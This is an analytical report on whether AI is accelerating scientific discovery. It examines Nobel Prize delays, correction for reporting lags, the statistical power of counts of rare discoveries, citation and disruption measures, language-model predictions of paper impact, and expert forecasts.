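A committee that honours the best discovery first produces a different pattern. Suppose half of all prizeworthy discoveries are outstanding, and the committee honours these in the year they appear. In the other years it honours the oldest of the merely good ones, which have waited 20 years. The average delay is ten years, as before. If the rate of discovery then rises by half, an outstanding discovery appears in three years out of four instead of two. Good ones get only one award in four, so the average delay drops at once to five years. It then rises slowly as the good ones wait longer.

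| Time since the rate rose | Average delay, oldest first | Average delay, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 years | 10 years |
| Immediately after | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 years | 13.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 40 years | 20 years | 10 years |

A slowdown has the opposite effects. If the rate of discovery halved, a committee that honoured the best work first would find an outstanding discovery only one year in four. It would honour old work in the other three years, and the average delay would jump to 15 years. A committee that honoured the oldest work first would have the same delays for ten years, and then they would shrink. A lengthening delay can therefore mean faster or slower science, depending on how the committee chooses.

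Real Nobel committees reward some discoveries quickly and others only after decades. They honoured CRISPR after eight years and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, after six. But Peyton Rous waited from 1911 to 1966 for his medicine prize, as *Ten Simple Rules to Win a Nobel Prize* notes, and Syukuro Manabe waited about as long for the physics prize that honoured his climate models of the 1960s. Some of these waits are long because the importance of the work becomes clear only decades later, not because of a queue. The computational social scientist Yian Yin, quoted in Scientific American, calls such work "sleeping beauties".

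The best evidence for a shortage is the fall in quick awards. In the example of the committee that honours the best work first, faster discovery raises the share of immediate awards from 50 to 75 percent, but the real share of awards made within ten years fell to between 9 and 18 percent. That is hard to explain if committees promptly honoured outstanding work and scientists were producing more of it. Clancy doubts that committees are mainly clearing a backlog, because they still honour recent work about half the time and because the judges in Collison and Nielsen's survey did not rate discoveries of the 1980s especially highly.

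The physics prizes are a further reason to doubt that the queue is long. A committee with many worthy candidates could have split the prize between two separate achievements every year, but only 18 of the 53 physics prizes in Schindler's study were split this way. The limit of three laureates per prize rules out some splits, though, since two pairs of scientists can't share one award.

Supporters of the queue explanation can reply that a small surplus of discoveries would be enough to produce the trend. The average wait grew from about ten years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, or roughly a fifth of a year per year. By the formula above, a committee that honoured the oldest discoveries first would produce that growth if scientists made five prizeworthy discoveries for every four it honoured. That ratio could have stayed the same for all 80 years, so even if the queue fully explained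 the delay, the trend would not show that discoveries had become more frequent.

Other changes would lengthen the delay whatever happened to the rate of discovery:

- Scientists live longer, and only the living can win. A scientist who waited 40 years for recognition would seldom have survived to collect a prize in 1920, whereas Kagan won his at 95.
- Committees may favour older candidates, knowing that they can't honour them later.
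- Committees seldom honour the same specialty several years running, so two good discoveries in one specialty may have to take turns.
- Major results increasingly need several teams, with one proposing a theory and others confirming it years later.

杜 and 王 pass on the last three from an earlier study, which offered the points about older candidates and specialties as conjecture.

The delay also can't keep growing indefinitely. *The Nobel Prize delay* extended the trend and projected that the typical age of physics and chemistry laureates would pass American life expectancy by the end of this century. Fortunato says "it has to stop at some point". If committees respond by honouring recent work, or by dropping the ban on posthumous awards, the trend will change direction for reasons unrelated to the speed of science. That could easily happen while AI is spreading through laboratories.

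### The 2024 prizes for AI

Two of the three science Nobels in 2024 were awarded for work on AI. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize only four years after they presented the version of AlphaFold that predicts protein structures accurately. Someone looking for acceleration might count this short delay as an early sign.

Nobel committees gave quick awards long before AI could have had any effect. The 1987 physics prize honoured a discovery made only a year earlier, of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The 1988 chemistry prize, also for a protein structure, honoured work from 1982 to 1985, according to The Scientist's *From Discovery To Recognition*. A four-year wait is unusual, but committees had already made awards after shorter ones.

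The rest of the 2024 awards fit badly with the idea of faster science. The other half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker, who had designed a new protein in 2003. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for neural networks they had developed in the 1980s, about 40 years earlier. If the committees had been choosing from more excellent new work, the physics committee would not have needed to look back so far. A better explanation is that both committees had become convinced of AI's importance and honoured the people who built it, whatever the date of their work. The choice wasn't necessarily a response to fashion, because neural networks became important only in the 2010s and a careful committee would also have waited.

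Awarding a prize for a tool is also different from awarding one for what scientists found with it. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* points out that the 2024 prizes rewarded the science behind AI systems, not discoveries that AI had made. If AlphaFold has sped up biology, the prize record will show this through awards to biologists who used it. At the current average wait in medicine, a Nobel-winning discovery that a biologist made with AlphaFold in 2022 would receive its prize in about 2048.

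If AI were producing more outstanding discoveries and committees honoured them promptly, we would expect quick awards, for work less than ten years old, in fields unrelated to building AI. None has come since 2024. The 2025 prizes honoured work at least 20 years old, and the youngest discovery honoured in 2026, IceCube's, was 13 years old. But only about one prize in seven since 1985 has been quick. At that rate, six prizes in a row without a quick one would happen about 40 percent of the time, so the 2025 and 2026 prizes are almost no evidence about AI's effect either way.

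### Prizes with other rules

Other prizes have different rules, which remove some of the Nobel's problems and add others.

| Prize | What limits the number | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | A few awards a year | Little |
| Breakthrough Prizes (life sciences, physics, mathematics) | A few awards a year, plus special prizes at any time | Little |
| Fields Medal (mathematics) | Two to four medals every four years | Winners must be under 40 |
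| Test-of-time awards (mostly computer science) | One or a few papers per conference | The conference sets the age, often about ten years |

The Lasker and Breakthrough committees often honour a discovery before the Nobel committee does, and both honoured AlphaFold in 2023. The Breakthrough organisers can also give a special prize at any time. In 2016 they gave one for the first detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space, within three months of its announcement, and divided the money among about a thousand people. The Nobel committee honoured the same discovery the following year but could name only three people. Early prizes can help to predict later ones, but quick committees are more likely to honour work that later seems less important.

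The Fields Medal can't show a lengthening delay between a result and its prize, because a mathematician who waits too long passes the age limit. If the delay grew, older mathematicians would instead be missing from the list of winners. The medal also excludes major results by anyone over 40, so if AI helped older mathematicians most, the list would not show the gain.

Test-of-time awards are the most useful prizes for comparing years. The AI conference NeurIPS, for example, chooses from papers about ten years old, so it judges all winners at about the same age. However, the awards mostly cover computer science, and each conference decides in advance how many to give, so the number of winners can't be used to tell whether science is speeding up.

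Not every prize has a growing delay. *The Schmiedeberg Medal of the German Society for Experimental and Clinical Pharmacology* examined the 47 scientists who won that medal between 1956 and 2024. They received it on average about 21 years after their most productive five years, and this delay stayed fairly stable. The comparison with the Nobel is weak because the study measured the delay from a peak in publications, not from a discovery. But the result suggests that longer lives or more scientists don't inevitably lengthen the wait.

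### What prize lists miss or count twice

Counting all the discoveries honoured by many different prizes avoids the limit set by the fixed number of Nobels. But the number of prizes has grown enormously, which by itself would make the total rise. In 2018, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi examined more than 3,000 scientific prizes and over 10,000 winners. They found that a fairly small elite collected a large share of the awards despite the growth in prizes. Nearly two-thirds of the winners had more than one prize, and about one in seven had at least five.

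Because of this overlap, most of the prizes in a count are repeated honours. AlphaFold would appear at least three times in a pooled list, for the Lasker, the Breakthrough and the Nobel. Future Nobel laureates typically win many other awards first, so each famous discovery adds more entries as new prizes are created. To avoid this, an analyst can use a fixed set of prizes that existed throughout the period and count each discovery once.

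Even that count is hard to interpret. If a fixed set of prizes began honouring a wider range of discoveries, there might be more good candidates, or committees might be avoiding one another's choices. A narrower range could mean a shortage of candidates, or one discovery so important that every committee wanted to honour it.

Prize lists also omit deserving people, such as Poincaré. In 1855 the French writer Arsène Houssaye coined the phrase "the forty-first seat" for people who were worthy of the Académie Française but never got one of its forty seats. *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates* applies the idea to the Nobel Prize.

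*Ten Simple Rules to Win a Nobel Prize* describes laureates whose awards came much later because they had quarrelled with a current or future committee member. Such quarrels add noise but probably do little to distort comparisons between decades. Dividing prizes by field could distort them more. *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) identified 220 interdisciplinary papers among 10,000 leading ones, found that such work had grown since the mid-1990s, and called for a new credit system to suit it. Much of the work that applies AI to another science is interdisciplinary, so committees organised by discipline may be slow to recognise it.

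### Who gets the credit when AI helps

Only living people, organisations and institutions can win a Nobel Prize, and Schindler notes that in physics institutions can't win either. An AI system therefore can't win. If one makes a prizeworthy discovery, the committee can either honour the people who built or ran it or pass over the discovery. If it honours them, the discovery will be in the prize record, but the list of winners won't show that AI made it. An analyst who wants to use prize lists to measure AI's contribution will have to read the papers behind each award and record what the AI did.

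In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who heads Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI system that can make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2050. The system has to work "fully or highly autonomously", choosing its own questions and experiments. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, said in 2025 that this would happen by 2030 at the latest. The prize record would be a slow way to find out whether an AI had succeeded, because at today's pace a committee would take decades to recognise the discovery, and it would then have to decide who should get the credit.

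The limit of three people per prize may cause more trouble than the ban on machines. The AlphaFold paper had more than 30 authors, and two of them won the prize. Halzen won the 2026 physics prize alone, for an observatory that hundreds of scientists built and ran. He told the Academy that the project had begun as a collaboration with many people's help, according to Xinhua's *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026). The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis suggests committees may start to avoid discoveries for which they can't pick out three people. AI could push the record in either direction. If it lets one or two scientists do the work of a large team, committees will find their discoveries easier to honour. But committees may have no obvious person to name if large company teams make discoveries with AI systems that do much of the intellectual work, and such discoveries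 could drop out of the prize lists just as they become common.

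## How many years each measure needs to show a change

Suppose the rate of major discoveries doubled in every field at the start of 2026 and stayed at the new level. Expert ratings, disruption scores and prizes would all miss the change for years. Recognition takes time, so records of recent discoveries are incomplete. Major discoveries are also rare, so even with complete records, it would take years to distinguish a doubled rate from chance.

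### Why the latest years look empty

Prize records undercount recent work because some of its prizes have not yet been awarded, a problem called right truncation. Sweden's daily counts of Covid-19 deaths in 2020 had the same problem, over days instead of decades. They always seemed to be falling because the latest deaths had not yet been reported. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020) call this an illusion of a downward trend in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*.

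According to the figures in *The Nobel Prize delay*, an average of 14 percent of Nobel Prizes across the three sciences since 1985 have gone to work up to ten years old, and 46 percent to work up to 20 years old. If scientists made 100 prizeworthy discoveries in 2016 and 200 in 2026, committees that kept to this timetable but could honour any number of discoveries would, by 2036, have honoured 46 from 2016 and 28 from 2026. The count for 2026 would be 39 percent lower than the count for 2016, even though the number of prizeworthy discoveries had doubled.

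The standard correction divides each year's count by the share of discoveries that normally receive recognition by that age:

estimated total = number recognised so far ÷ share normally recognised by that age

In the example, 46 / 0.46 gives 100 discoveries for 2016, and 28 / 0.14 gives 200 for 2026. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) uses this method on security breaches, which companies often disclose late. Marriott, for example, reported a 2014 breach in 2018. The raw counts of breaches fell in recent months, but the corrected counts rose.

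The shares have to come from past delays. A simple tally would understate these delays because it leaves out recent work that will be recognized only after a long wait. Sangari and Dallal avoid this by dividing the number of cases with a given delay by the estimated number of cases old enough to have had it. The data still can't show a delay longer than any yet observed. The longest wait for a science Nobel so far is 61 years, in physics, according to Scientific American.

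Analysts can avoid the correction by counting each discovery in the year it is recognized. Microsoft's security records, for example, date each vulnerability by when the company fixed and disclosed it, as METR notes. With this method, the counts for the latest years are complete, but a rise takes a long time to appear. If the rate of discovery doubled in 2026, and committees kept to the Nobel timetable with no limit on awards, they would give only 14 percent more awards than before in 2036 and 46 percent more in 2046.

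### When the correction fails

Dividing by a very small share magnifies every error. Suppose that only 3 percent of discoveries are normally recognized within five years. If scientists made 100 discoveries in 2026, we would expect three to be recognized by 2031, and if they made 200, we would expect six. But when we expect three, chance alone produces six or more about 8 percent of the time, and dividing six by 3 percent would give an estimate of 200 discoveries when scientists had made only 100.

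The share itself may also be wrong. If it were really 6 percent, six of 100 discoveries would be on the list, and an analyst who divided by 3 percent would report a doubling that had not happened. Sangari and Dallal point out that the same error of three percentage points hardly matters when nearly all the cases have been counted. Using 93 percent instead of 96 percent would change the estimate by only about 3 percent.

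A share that changes over time causes a worse problem, because more data won't fix it. Before 1940, about half of science Nobels went to work up to ten years old. Someone who applied that share to modern discoveries would estimate only about a quarter of the true number. Sangari and Dallal found that delays in reporting breaches also changed, with the typical short delay growing from less than 60 days in early 2016 to about 140 days two years later. When they compared their estimates with the counts a year later, those made with data to the end of 2017 were too low for the most recent months, while those made with another year of data were generally too high.

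AI could change the share if committees honoured AI-assisted work more quickly because it is in the news. The kind of discovery could also change. In Schindler's data, discoveries that confirm earlier predictions win Nobels sooner than surprises do, so if there were more of them, more discoveries could win quickly even if the total number stayed the same.

A change in the mix of fields could also create a false rise. Suppose a fast field recognises 40 percent of its discoveries within five years and a slow field 10 percent. If each makes 100 discoveries, 50 of the 200 are recognised after five years, or 25 percent. If the fast field then makes 150 and the slow one 50, the total is still 200, but 65 are recognised. Dividing 65 by 25 percent gives an estimate of 260, which is 30 percent too high. Such a shift is plausible because many of AI's early results are in mathematics and computing,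 where a computer or another expert can often check a result soon after it appears.

In all of these cases, the early data can't show which explanation is right. The 28 discoveries from 2026 on the list in 2036 could be the first of 200 recognised at the usual speed or the first of 100 recognised twice as fast. The analyst would have to wait until the 2040s to see whether recognition of the 2026 work continued at a high rate or tailed off.

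Researchers could test the correction on patents because they later obtained the missing records. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) compared a widely used US patent database that ended in 2006 with records running to 2012. In the older database, applications seemed to peak in 2001, although the patent office's figures showed that filings kept rising. The false peak came from the delay between application and grant. After the usual corrections, several thousand patents were still missing, and the shortfall in citations was largest for patents from 1998, eight years before the data ended.

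Dass, Nanda and Xiao (2017) ran a similar test with an update to 2010. They found that the corrections worked poorly towards the end of the older database, and that published findings relying on its last few years did not hold up. Anyone looking for a recent effect of AI would also be relying on the last few years of their data.

The correction may also be least accurate for the most important work. Lerner and Seru cite evidence that fundamental patents keep attracting citations for much longer than routine ones, so a correction based on the average patent would underestimate the fundamental ones. They conclude that it may take a decade or more to get a good sense of a patent's influence.

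The safest alternative is to leave out years whose citation counts are still incomplete. Clancy describes a study of how easily new papers join the most-cited in their field. It had citation data to 2014 but only included papers up to 2000. With the same 14-year margin, a study could not include papers from 2026 until 2040.

### How many discoveries a count needs

Even if recognition were immediate, small counts would vary by chance. For events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count:

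P(k events) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is the expected number of events and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. An analyst calculates μ from the baseline, then uses the formula to pick a threshold that the count would reach no more than 5 percent of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. A count at or above the threshold is evidence of a rise. The test's power is the probability that the count will reach the threshold if the rate really has risen, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent.

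Suppose the baseline predicts nine events. Chance alone produces 15 or more about 4 percent of the time, so the threshold is 15. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 18, and the count will reach 15 about 79 percent of the time. To have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, an analyst therefore needs a period in which the baseline predicts about nine events. Detecting a larger rise requires fewer events.

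| True rise in the rate | Events the baseline must predict | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 | 40 | 5% | 79% |
| Doubling | 9 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| Tripling | 3 | 7 | 3% | 79% |
| Tenfold | 0.3 | 2 | 4% | 80% |

For a rise by a factor of r, a good approximation is

baseline events needed ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84√r) / (r − 1))²

where 1.64 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. It gives 8.0 for a doubling and 2.4 for a tripling. The exact numbers are a little higher because events come in whole numbers.

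If biologists make one discovery on the scale of CRISPR each year, as Amodei guesses, detecting a doubling would take nine years, until the end of 2034, and detecting a 50 percent rise would take 30 years.

Delayed recognition multiplies these requirements. If only 14 percent of discoveries are on the list after ten years, the baseline must include about 64 discoveries for nine to be on it. If only 3 percent are on the list, the baseline must include 300. An analyst can reach those numbers sooner by pooling many fields, but must then account for differences in how quickly fields recognise work.

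The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows the baseline rate exactly and that discoveries are independent. If the baseline comes from counting events over an equally long earlier period, the test needs about twice as many events, because chance affects both counts. One new AI system might produce several discoveries within a month, and such clusters make high counts more common even when the long-run rate is the same. If the analyst checks the count every year and announces a rise the first time it passes the threshold, the chance of a false alarm will also be far higher than 5 percent.

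### The Nobel Prizes from 2036 to 2045

Although the number of Nobels can't rise, a larger share could go to recent work. Starting in 2036, all work less than ten years old at the time of the award will date from 2026 or later. Three science prizes a year make 30 awards from 2036 through 2045. At the rate since 1985, about 4.2 of them would go to work less than ten years old.

If there were twice as many recent discoveries, each with the same chance of winning as before, their share of the awards would rise from 14 percent to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.86), or about 25 percent, which is an average of 7.4 awards out of 30. At the old rate, eight or more awards would go to recent work by chance about 5 percent of the time, so eight is the threshold for detecting a change. Even after waiting until 2045, the test would detect a doubling only 46 percent of the time.

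This calculation assumes that:

- the 14 percent share still holds, although waits have grown since the researchers measured it;
- committees choose roughly at random from the prizeworthy work, and don't change how much they favour recent discoveries;
- the prizes are independent of one another;
- only work less than ten years old counts double.

The last assumption overstates the test's chance of detecting the doubling. From 2037, some of the work aged ten to 20 years will also date from after the rise. That age group normally receives about a third of the awards. If its newer discoveries count double too, they will compete with the most recent work for awards, and the expected number of quick awards falls from 7.4 to about 6.6. The test would then miss the doubling about two times in three.

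Waiting longer doesn't help much either. A permanent doubling in the rate of discovery would raise the share of quick awards only temporarily. As more of the older candidates also date from after 2026, recent work will lose its advantage, and its share will return to 14 percent once all of them do. By the same method, the rate would have to rise three- to fivefold to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in awards up to 2045. The average delay is no more useful, since it can rise or fall when discovery speeds up.

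### Disruption scores and expert ratings

Disruption scores cover millions of papers, so chance has almost no effect on them, but they are available only after a long delay. CD5 needs five years of citations, and as Fang and Evans explain, a database that ends in 2014 can score papers only up to 2009. Papers from 2026 therefore can't be scored before 2031, and in practice the full citations for 2031 won't be available until early 2032.

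Even then, the average CD5 score would barely move. In the 2023 study's data, the average Nobel-winning paper scored only about 0.09 higher than the average paper. If one paper in a thousand reports a major discovery and scores like a Nobel winner, doubling the number of such papers would raise the average by about 0.0001. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 because a few percent of papers score exactly 1. With a million papers a year, chance alone would typically move the average by 0.0002, and a small change in the share of records with no references could move it by 0.02. The average CD5 therefore can't detect a doubling of major discoveries, even over many years.

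Missing data can greatly distort a baseline. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) examined the 2023 study's patent results, which left out all citations to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 that built on work from the 1960s could therefore seem to have few or no predecessors. An earlier version of the paper, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), attributes 88 percent of the reported fall in disruptiveness between 1980 and 2010 to this gap. Someone who projected the reported fall forward to 2026 would set the baseline too low and could mistake a flat trend for an acceleration.

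Expert ratings can be ready sooner, but older discoveries benefit from a longer record. Suppose that a discovery from 1996 and one from 2026 are equally important, and that the newer one has so far shown only half of its consequences. If judges score what they can see, the older discovery will have twice the Bradley-Terry score and win two-thirds of the comparisons. A real doubling in importance would then look like no change. Publicity can bias ratings the other way, since judges may overrate a widely discussed new result.

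A fair comparison would be between discoveries from 2021 rated in 2026 and discoveries from 2026 rated in 2031. The first round has to happen now, before judges learn how the 2021 work turned out. If each round covers about 700 papers and 9 percent of the older group earn a high rating, as in the Wellcome study, the comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 13 percent, which is an increase of roughly 45 percent in the share of highly rated papers.

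The table assumes that the rate of discovery rose at the start of 2026. For comparison, it includes the mathematician Ben Green's fixed list of 100 open problems, for which METR counts 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025. Solutions to listed problems are recognized quickly, so the only delay comes from waiting for enough of them to show a change.

| Measure | Earliest usable date | Events per year at the baseline | Smallest change it can detect |
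|---|---|---|---|
| Green's list of open problems | Mid-2027 for a tripling, end of 2030 for a doubling | Just under 2 | A tripling or a doubling, depending on the date |
| Expert ratings at five years old | 2031, if judges rate the work of 2021 now | About 60 highly rated papers in a sample of 700 | A rise of about 45 percent in the share of highly rated papers |
| Average CD5 | 2031, or early 2032 in practice | Millions of papers | About 0.02, some 200 times the effect of a doubling in major discoveries |
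| Major discoveries in biology, if recognised at once | End of 2034 | About 1 | A doubling |
| Share of Nobels for work under ten years old | 2045 | About 0.4 | A three- to fivefold rise |

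## Getting earlier readings from ratings, citations and prizes

Ratings, citations and prizes all have faster versions, called early signals, which are available within months or a few years. An early signal can show acceleration only if it identifies work that will later earn recognition and its scale stays constant, so that a higher reading next year means more good work. Researchers have tested the first condition far more often than the second.

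### Grading results while they are new

Post-publication review, such as that by F1000 and Wellcome, provides ratings soon after a paper appears. Those ratings accounted for only 6 to 14 percent of the variation in papers' citations about six years later, so they are a poor guide to any single paper, although random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of papers.

METR (2026) graded ideas instead of papers in a study of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. With help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, METR reviewed the code change behind each record and graded how deep the idea was.

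| Depth | What earned the grade |
|---|---|
| Shallow | Updating a software library or tuning a setting |
| Moderate | An adaptation that took expertise |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected one from another area |
| Breakthrough | A new research contribution that others adopted widely |

Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a speedup of about 21-fold, and deeper ones for a factor of only 1.5, so an idea's depth is a poor guide to its effect. A second grade recorded whether contributors had imported, adapted or invented the idea. They invented one of the first 20 ideas and a third of the later ones. METR notes that early contributors were catching up with published research, which left less to borrow later, so the increase may not mean that contributors became more original.

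Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were graded shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. METR thinks four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas, since recent human records look much the same. The grades also lag, because an idea must be widely adopted to be graded a breakthrough. Muon, a training method from an early record, earned that grade after developers used it in large commercial models. The AI records date from late 2025 and early 2026, so they had almost no chance of earning it.

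With only one set of grades, nobody can tell how often two graders would agree. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR did make such a comparison in a follow-up on the effort behind the records. An AI model and two leading contributors gave the same estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent speedup. METR calls that figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on failed ideas, which are not in the list of records.

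### The first years of citations

Early citations predict later ones well. *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici, 2019) examined 123,128 Italian publications from 2004 to 2006. It predicted each paper's citations after nine years from its early citations and its journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to the journal's recent papers). The ranges below come from two versions of the model.

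| Citations counted up to | Variation explained (R²) | Correlation with nine-year citations |
|---|---|---|
| End of the publication year | 0.23–0.28 | 0.48–0.53 |
| One year later | 0.55–0.58 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Two years later | 0.71–0.74 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Three years later | 0.80–0.85 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Five years later | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96–0.97 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the nine-year total includes the early citations. Even at three years, the typical prediction was wrong by 34 to 40 percent. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation among the most cited quarter of papers, but less than a quarter within each of the other quarters. About 14 percent of papers had no citations after three years, and for those it explained almost none of the variation.

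Accuracy was lowest in mathematics, where AI's effect has appeared early. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes earlier work in which, for mathematics and computer science, a journal's impact factor predicted later citations better than early citations did. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) found that two-year citation counts underestimate the later impact of papers that collect 400 or more citations in 30 years.

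The extreme cases are "sleeping beauties", papers that other scientists ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured them with a "beauty coefficient". They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and added up how far the paper fell below the line:

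B = sum over years of (line − citations that year) / max(1, citations that year)

A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak scores 0. A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then ten in its peak year scores 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45, which would put it in the top 1 percent of the 22 million papers in the study. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen scored 2,258. Its citations began to rise sharply in 1994, and those of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson did so in 2002.

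Ke and colleagues found a continuous range between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which are recognized late, and they argue against judging impact by short-term citations. They are right about judging a single paper, but late recognition matters less when comparing years, because the undercount is the same in every period if the same share of good papers is recognized late. Long delays before recognition are also uncommon. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being recognized falls steeply the longer it is neglected.

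But AI could change that share. About 80 percent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. If AI search tools help scientists find relevant work in unfamiliar fields, good papers may be cited sooner, and early citations would rise even if the number of discoveries stayed the same.

The larger problem is that citation counts inflate over time. At the rate Petersen and colleagues found, papers from 2026 would have a pool of citations about 29 percent larger than papers from 2021 had, so more of them would pass any fixed threshold, such as 50 citations in three years. Ranking papers within each year removes this drift, but it also fixes the number of papers in the top 1 percent. Early citations can therefore help an analyst choose which papers to show to judges, but they can't be used to count major discoveries.

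Disruption scores are already a poor guide to Nobel papers after five years, and they would be worse after two, when many papers have only a handful of citations. If three later papers cite the focal work but none of its references, and a fourth cites both, the variant without *n_k* gives 0.5. If one of those three had also cited one of the references, the score would be zero.

### Scores that need only the text

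Text-based measures of novelty are available on the day of publication because they need no citations. An analyst can count the pairs of technical terms in a paper that no earlier paper has combined, or have a language model turn each abstract into a vector and measure the distance to the nearest earlier abstract. Both scores tend to fall as the literature grows, even if scientists are as inventive as before, because fewer combinations remain unused and the nearest earlier abstract gets closer. Comparing every paper with a fixed-size random sample of earlier papers, such as 100,000 from the previous five years, would remove most of this drift.

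A trivial or mistaken paper can also combine terms in a new way, so a novel paper isn't necessarily important. To get closer to measuring importance, an analyst can divide a paper's similarity to later papers by its similarity to earlier ones. This ratio is higher for papers that differ from earlier work and resemble later work, but the analyst has to wait years for the later papers.

AI models can instead estimate a paper's impact directly. In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models pairs of papers or related materials, such as code repositories, from the same field and asked which had the greater impact. For papers, the models received only titles and abstracts. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also fine-tuned two small models by training them further on examples of the task.

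| What the models had to pick | Models as released | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The paper with at least twice the citations | 53–69% correct | 65–70% |
| The paper with at least twice the patent references | 50–60% | 63–64% |
| The winner of a best-paper award | 61% on average | 75% on average |
| The Nobel-winning paper, against another by the same scientist | 74% on average | 90% on average |

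The Nobel result is the least trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included famous papers, so the models may be recognising winners rather than predicting them. They argue that memory can't be the main factor, because fine-tuning helped so much. But James (2025), in *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, counted only 712 Nobel papers in the same dataset, and the benchmark's design implies at least 17,000 Nobel pairs, so each winning paper must appear in more than 20 pairs on average. If the same papers appear in both the training and the test pairs, a fine-tuned model could score well by remembering them.

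*LLM4Impact* (2026) gives a model a paper's journal, authors, institutions and references as well as its text, and reports rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.81 for citations over the first five years. A model with that information can do well by favouring famous authors and journals. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 107,615 biotechnology papers with the papers' later citations in patents. The models were better than random selection at finding papers with high patent impact, but their performance differed substantially between fields, journals and countries.

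Even an accurate predictor can't count rare discoveries by itself. Suppose 100 of 100,000 papers report major discoveries, and a model scores a major paper above an ordinary one 90 percent of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary papers pass will admit 999 of them and about 30 major ones. Doubling the major discoveries would raise the total from 1,029 to about 1,059, or 3 percent. But experts could read those thousand or so papers, and they would find about 61 major ones instead of 30.

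Using the same model to compare papers from different years creates another bias. Text up to 2025 may show how papers from 2015 turned out but can't show this for papers from 2026, so a model trained on it may rate the older papers higher. Hindsight affects human judges in the same way, but a saved copy of a model learns nothing after its training ends. An analyst can score new papers with a saved model today and score new papers in five years with a newer model, provided that each model's training ended shortly before the papers it scores appeared. Both models would also have to score a shared set of papers published after the newer model's training ended, to put their scores on one scale.

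### Prizes that come before the Nobel

The Lasker Award for basic medical research often comes before a Nobel. Seven of the 15 awards from 2001 to 2015 honoured work that has also won a Nobel. The gaps were 0, 3, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 16 years, with a median of four. With only 15 awards, the long-run share that also win a Nobel could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters. Six of the 11 Nobel prizes in medicine from 2016 to 2026 included at least one scientist who already had a Lasker of some kind. Deisseroth and Hegemann, for example, won theirs in 2021, five years before their Nobel.

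A Lasker is therefore good evidence that a discovery is a serious Nobel candidate, but it saves little time. If a discovery made in 2022 would normally win its Nobel in about 2048, a four-year lead would put the Lasker in about 2044. There is also only one basic award a year, so the number of Laskers can't rise with the number of discoveries.

### Asking people to forecast recognition

Researchers can also ask people to predict judges' later opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts on AI and its effects, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts and 58 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 20 percent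 chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The median superforecaster also gave about 20 percent for 2030.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, about 14 months later. Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had proved that a smooth fluid can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI believes this settles another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, but does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

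The experts may still be right about 2030, because the question depends on the Clay Institute accepting a proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He notes that the only problem Clay has so far recognised as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication. At that pace, a proof published in 2027 would be recognised in 2034.

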